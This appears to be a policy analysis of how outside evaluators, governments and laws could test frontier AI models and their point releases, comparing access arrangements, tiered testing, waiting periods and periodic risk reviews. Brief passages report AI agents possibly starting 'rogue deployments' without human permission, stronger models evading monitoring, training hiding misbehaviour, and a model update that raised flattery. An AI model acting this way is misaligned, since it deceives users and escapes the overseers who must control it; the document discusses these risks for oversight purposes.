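More access gives thieves more ways in. An account that reaches models without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, and a permanent account would be exposed for much longer than one created for a two-week test. An inspector could also leak what they saw.

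But the tester doesn't need a copy of the weights. A tester with an account sends requests to the developer's computers and gets back only answers. Evaluators on site can work on company equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, and the protocols that OpenAI published for its pilot include a secure on-site environment. These precautions reduce the danger, but a stolen account could still give somebody a powerful hacking tool until the developer noticed. That is a good reason to have few accounts, log how testers use them, and switch on the safeguard-free versions only when someone is testing them.

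Trade secrets are a harder problem, because protecting them can prevent anyone else from checking a finding. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

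*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Under OpenAI's somewhat similar terms for Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but cannot ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

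These rules protect the company's secrets reasonably well, so the objection does not justify keeping evaluators out. But readers have to trust the evaluator where they can't see the evidence. Government evaluators could share more with other officials under secrecy rules, though the public might learn even less from them.

### Capture and political misuse

Inspectors who spend months beside a company's engineers may come to see things as the company does. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is not properly independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works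 in a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

The point about authority is stronger than the one about social ties, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss a supervisor who asks awkward questions. The point about social ties is also fair, but few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and most of those people know each other. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

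Commercial ties may prove harder to manage. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. (Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors could bring it business.)

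Government staff would not depend on the developer for their pay, but they would still work alongside its employees every day, and some might hope to work there later. An agency would therefore need to rotate them between companies and limit which jobs they could take after leaving.

Government inspectors would also answer to politicians. Axios reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as CAISI's director after four days. The reported order in June to stop publishing is another sign of political control. An administration could use what its inspectors learned to favour one company over another, or bury a finding that embarrassed an ally. It would also know about unreleased models long before anyone else outside the developer.

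One reply is that governments can already interfere without inspectors, as the June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Officials with their own test results might have acted more precisely, but they might also have acted more often, which weakens this reply. A law could offer better protection by limiting what officials may do with the information and requiring them to publish at least their main conclusions. If a second tester, such as a foreign institute or a non-profit, also had access, it would be harder to hide or distort a result.

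### Goodwill and staffing

These arrangements all depend on the developer's consent. An agreement can stop working quickly, as it did when Britain lost early access in September 2026, and OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months. The White House accord does little to reduce this dependence on consent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's message to companies as "police yourselves". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

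Amodei answers that good practice spreads through competition, because staff and customers prefer companies that behave responsibly. OpenAI's promise followed Anthropic's within days, which supports him. But two months later OpenAI delivered something narrower than Altman had promised, and competition alone did nothing to close the gap. Only a legal right of access would fully answer the objection. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having one, but it has to use its power to demand access case by case.

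Staffing limits the most ambitious version of standing access. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. A government that put six evaluators in each of five companies would need 30 people for one line of inquiry. With separate teams for hacking, biology and alignment, it would need 90, not counting anyone needed to write new tests. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing through a stronger CAISI, arguing that no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. This supports giving CAISI more staff but doesn't show that it already has enough.

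A permanent account needs far fewer people. A small team could maintain the automated tests for all five companies and call in specialists when a score changed. A government short of staff could sensibly start with such an account. It would then learn much sooner when a released model had changed, but it would still know nothing about the models that companies were training or using in-house.

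## Other proposals for testing updates

Several proposals would keep separate tests or reviews rather than rely on standing access, but would change what triggers them, how long they last, or who does them. Some would cover every point release. Others would cover a release only if it raised the model's capabilities enough, or if a tester already had it.

### Notice of every update

Under a notice rule, the developer would tell testers about each change to a model on sale, since they can't ask to test an update they don't know about. The developer would also report whether the weights, safeguards or tools had changed, and how the new version scored against the old one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on how far test results carry over to new conditions, recommends change logs and pinned versions, which stay fixed under a known name. It lists a revised prompt among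 the changes that should reopen an earlier conclusion, so a rule along these lines would cover updates without a new version number as well as point releases.

Giving notice would take little extra work, since a developer needs most of this information anyway. The weakness is that the developer writes the summary and may understate the change. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was fairly subtle, and would presumably have described it that way. Still, an honest notice would have mentioned the new reward based on users' ratings, which might have prompted a tester to check for flattery.

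Notice would also allow test results to expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's filters, for example, would lapse if Anthropic replaced the classifier that CAISI had tested. (Miles Brundage now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.)

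### Matching the test to the change

A tiered system would give small updates a quick check and large ones a full test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how hard it is to see what changed, and how broad a claim the tester wants to make. Testers could reuse their task definitions and scoring methods, but would need new evidence about the model's answers whenever the model had changed materially.

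Someone also has to define the tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives zero for evaluation frequency to a developer that promised to re-evaluate its models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". It recommends two measurable triggers instead, a fixed period and a set increase in effective compute. Anthropic's policy had both until the company rewrote it in February 2026.

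Measurable triggers are harder to dispute, but compute is a poor guide to the effects of small updates. A short round of post-training can use little computing power and still make a model much better at one task, and loosening a filter uses no training. Testing after a fixed period would eventually catch both changes, possibly several releases later. A better first tier would be to run automated tests on every update and use the results to decide whether people need to look further.

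Brundage and colleagues suggest scheduling audits according to how quickly their subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track the model's public behaviour in between. They also define four assurance levels, which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. They recommend the first level, roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. The second, with more access to private information, is their near-term goal for the leading companies, while the top two are not yet feasible.

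This plan covers point releases. It would be expensive because it needs many more auditors, a system to accredit them, and an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Some of the paper's several dozen authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and could expect more of it if the plan were adopted.

### A minimum access window

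Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a June 2026 proposal for legislation, would let a government agency find a developer in violation if an outside evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" to do the job properly. Possible remedies include fines and a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the problem.

The framework doesn't say how many days are enough. That makes sense because a filter check takes less time than a biology exercise, but it leaves the developer and the evaluator to argue over the number, and the agency might not settle the dispute until the model is on sale. The provision applies to the evaluations that the framework requires, and the framework doesn't require one for every point release.

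A fixed number of days for testing would be easier to enforce, but if it applied to every update, it would delay each release, even trivial ones, by up to that long. The period would also have to start when testers have working access, rather than when the developer hands over the model.

#### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposal of November 30 would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

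The 14 days apply after Anthropic trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A point release could therefore qualify. Mythos 5.1 probably would have, since Anthropic called it its most capable model yet. Opus 5.5 is harder to classify because it roughly matched Mythos 5.1 at hacking.

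The 60-day wait restricts only the model's use in research to make future models more capable, so Anthropic could still sell the model on the first day. It doesn't require anyone to test the model, although an evaluator could use the time to do so. It would mainly hinder the developer's research. A company that produced a stronger model every six weeks would have to build each one without help from the one before it, which would still be in its waiting period.

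Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He imagines that today's models might be six generations of Claude away from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks of delay, or less if Anthropic can do other useful work during them. This is a strong objection to using the wait to slow AI development. For testing, 14 days is about what METR already gets, and 60 to 90 days would be a large improvement.

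### Periodic review of a company's risks

Some proposals would have outsiders regularly assess the whole company instead of each model. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get the report's full text, access to the developer's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions, and would then publish a review.

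A company would need a separate system card only when it put a model on general sale that was materially more capable than its earlier models in a relevant area, or that had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. Many point releases would meet neither condition. A model restricted to selected partners, as Mythos Preview was, would not need a separate card either, but the next risk report would have to cover it.

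METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out a similar plan with three lines of inquiry:

- What a company's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training might be hiding worse misbehaviour.
- Whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm.
- How much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns the company's monitoring and working methods, which a point release may not change, and this is a good reason not to repeat the whole inquiry for every update. But a stronger model could evade monitoring that caught its predecessor, so the answer to the second question can go out of date even if the monitoring stays the same.

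#### What the reviews have achieved

Reviewers have been willing to disagree with the company they review. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and cited problems with its analytical rigour. The review was published on May 8, a month after Anthropic released the much more capable Mythos Preview to its partners.

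The depth of these reviews varies. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in the company's argument, but it can't discover an ability that the company's own tests missed.

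METR went further in a pilot in February and March 2026, when it had access to internal models at four companies. It judged that AI agents there could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could have dropped out silently at any point before approving the use of their private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

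Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. In late 2025, METR (2025) wrote that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its funding update. METR accepts no payment from companies for these assessments.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until companies state their claims more precisely, two competent reviewers could read the same report and reasonably disagree about whether its claims are sound.

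### Minimum conditions for evaluators

Evaluators have also tried to set standards for their own work. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent evaluations (cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Conrad Stosz of Transluce and Charles Foster of METR are among AEF-1's authors. If enough evaluators refused to work below a common minimum, a developer would find it harder to replace a demanding evaluator with a lenient one.

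Anthropic calls the same problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests in its framework that agencies address it by rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The framework would also let evaluators publish their concerns freely, except for confidential information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, takes a looser position, describing outside assessments that its member companies use "where appropriate".

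The EU may define access in much more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the change, draft rules specify that regulators can request access under the AI Act to a model's weights and the systems that host it, as well as every level of access that the company gives its own employees. These rules concern evaluations by the European Commission, so they wouldn't help a private tester working under a contract.

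Giving testers more access also increases security risks. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, compares types of access and their risks, and proposes that developers and testers adopt common access tiers. Google supported the study. METR, an evaluator, reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

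Outside evaluators also need funding that doesn't give the funder control over them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. This would weaken an evaluator's financial tie to any single company, but the industry would still be paying for its own inspection.

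A minimum condition would apply equally to tests of point releases and new models, but the developer could still choose which updates to have tested.

### Shared results between governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes the European Union and nine countries, among them Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and has since produced its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. UK AISI expects agreed methods to make evaluations easier to compare.

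Comparable methods would also let governments share the work. If two institutes took turns testing updates and exchanged results, they would cover every update without extra testing. They would need to use the same tasks, tools and limits. UK AISI's token cap lowered GPT-5.5's results on its longest cyber tasks, so an institute without the cap could report an improvement in the next version that came only from the different limit.

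The arrangement would also depend on politics. In September the White House asked companies to hold models back from UK AISI, so it may not want to send the institute its own results. CAISI may also be unable to share results that rest on classified information. The network's guidance on how to evaluate a model well applies as much to point releases as to new models, but it doesn't require anyone to test either.

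### An assessor between developer and agency

Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake.

Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme that vets cloud computing services. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

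Liu accepts that another step takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have staff, secure facilities and government contracts. The centres don't depend on developers for funding, so they would have no stake in whether a particular model received the designation.

Their independence from the government is less convincing. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would appoint the assessors and already pays them. A centre that disputed the NSA's judgement of a model would be contradicting part of its main customer. Publishing a summary of each assessment would help, though the classified benchmark limits how much anyone could publish.

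The plan would improve decisions about models that reach the government. Because it builds on a voluntary process, it would cover a point release only if the developer submitted it. The extra step would also have to fit within the order's 30-day limit, unless the developer agreed to wait longer.

### Bills and draft laws

Most of these proposals would need a law to bind an unwilling developer. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at deciding how the government should govern and restrict frontier models. The center wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. That power could apply to a point release, but it would do little to get the release tested unless the law also required testing.

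The two bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for the next Congress, in which their party will control both houses. President Trump could still veto it.

Amodei's outline for legislation would apply to updates at an earlier stage than the other proposals, according to Parekh. Companies would have to assess every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangerous abilities, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The law would need to specify whether a point release made by further training counts as a new run or as part of the old one.

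OpenAI also proposed a federal framework in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that the proposal describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, points to a similar gap in California. It supports California's law but says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

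In Britain, a minimum window or a duty to notify UK AISI would need either a new law or the companies' consent.

### Three updates in eight weeks

An invented example shows how three of these approaches differ in practice. All the figures below are assumptions, except the 16-week delay before a review appears, which is how long METR's November review took. Outsiders have fully tested version 5, which solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer then finishes three updates:

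- Version 5.1, ready in week 0, has new weights and solves 43%.
- Version 5.2, ready in week 4, has the same weights as 5.1 but a looser cyber filter.
- Version 5.3, ready in week 8, has new weights and solves 55%.

Under the tiered system, an update that gains less than five points over the last fully tested version gets a one-week automated check. If only the safeguards change, testers spend one week attacking the filter. Anything larger gets a four-week full test. Under the fixed window, testers get two weeks with every update. Under periodic review, the company's next risk report covers all models on sale in week 13, and the outside review appears 16 weeks later. A testing team is always free, and the developer releases each update as soon as the rule allows.

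| Update | Tiers | Fixed two-week window | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Automated check; on sale in week 1 | Standard tests; on sale in week 2 | On sale in week 0; review 29 weeks later |
| 5.2 | Attack on the new filter; on sale in week 5 | Standard tests; on sale in week 6 | On sale in week 4; review 25 weeks later |
| 5.3 | Full test; on sale in week 12 | Standard tests; on sale in week 10 | On sale in week 8; review 21 weeks later |
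| Total delay to releases | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | None |

The first two systems happen to take the same six weeks in this example, but the tiered system uses four of them on 5.3, the update that most needs testing. The fixed window gives 5.2 twice as long as a filter check takes, but gives 5.3 only half as long as a full test takes. A full test of 5.3 would also show how well the looser filter works with a stronger model, which the check in week 4 could not.

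Tiers depend on measuring the gain correctly. Suppose the developer runs the old and new versions on the same 100 tasks, and 5% of those tasks are ones that version 5 could solve but the new version fails. Version 5.1 would then appear to gain five points or more about one time in three, and an unnecessary full test would waste three weeks. Missing a necessary full test is a worse error, and it would happen about as often to an update with a true gain of six points. Version 5.3 would almost certainly get a full test, provided that the tasks measure the ability that improved.

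Periodic review doesn't delay updates, but its results depend heavily on timing. If the report covered models on sale in week 7 instead of week 13, it would miss 5.3, which was released a week later. With reports every 26 weeks, the first review to cover 5.3 would appear in week 49, 41 weeks after the model's release. A developer that kept up the same pace would have finished ten more updates by then.

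The review would still be useful, because a reviewer with access to the company's records could check whether the company had put updates in the right tier and whether the benchmark it used to sort them had missed an important gain.
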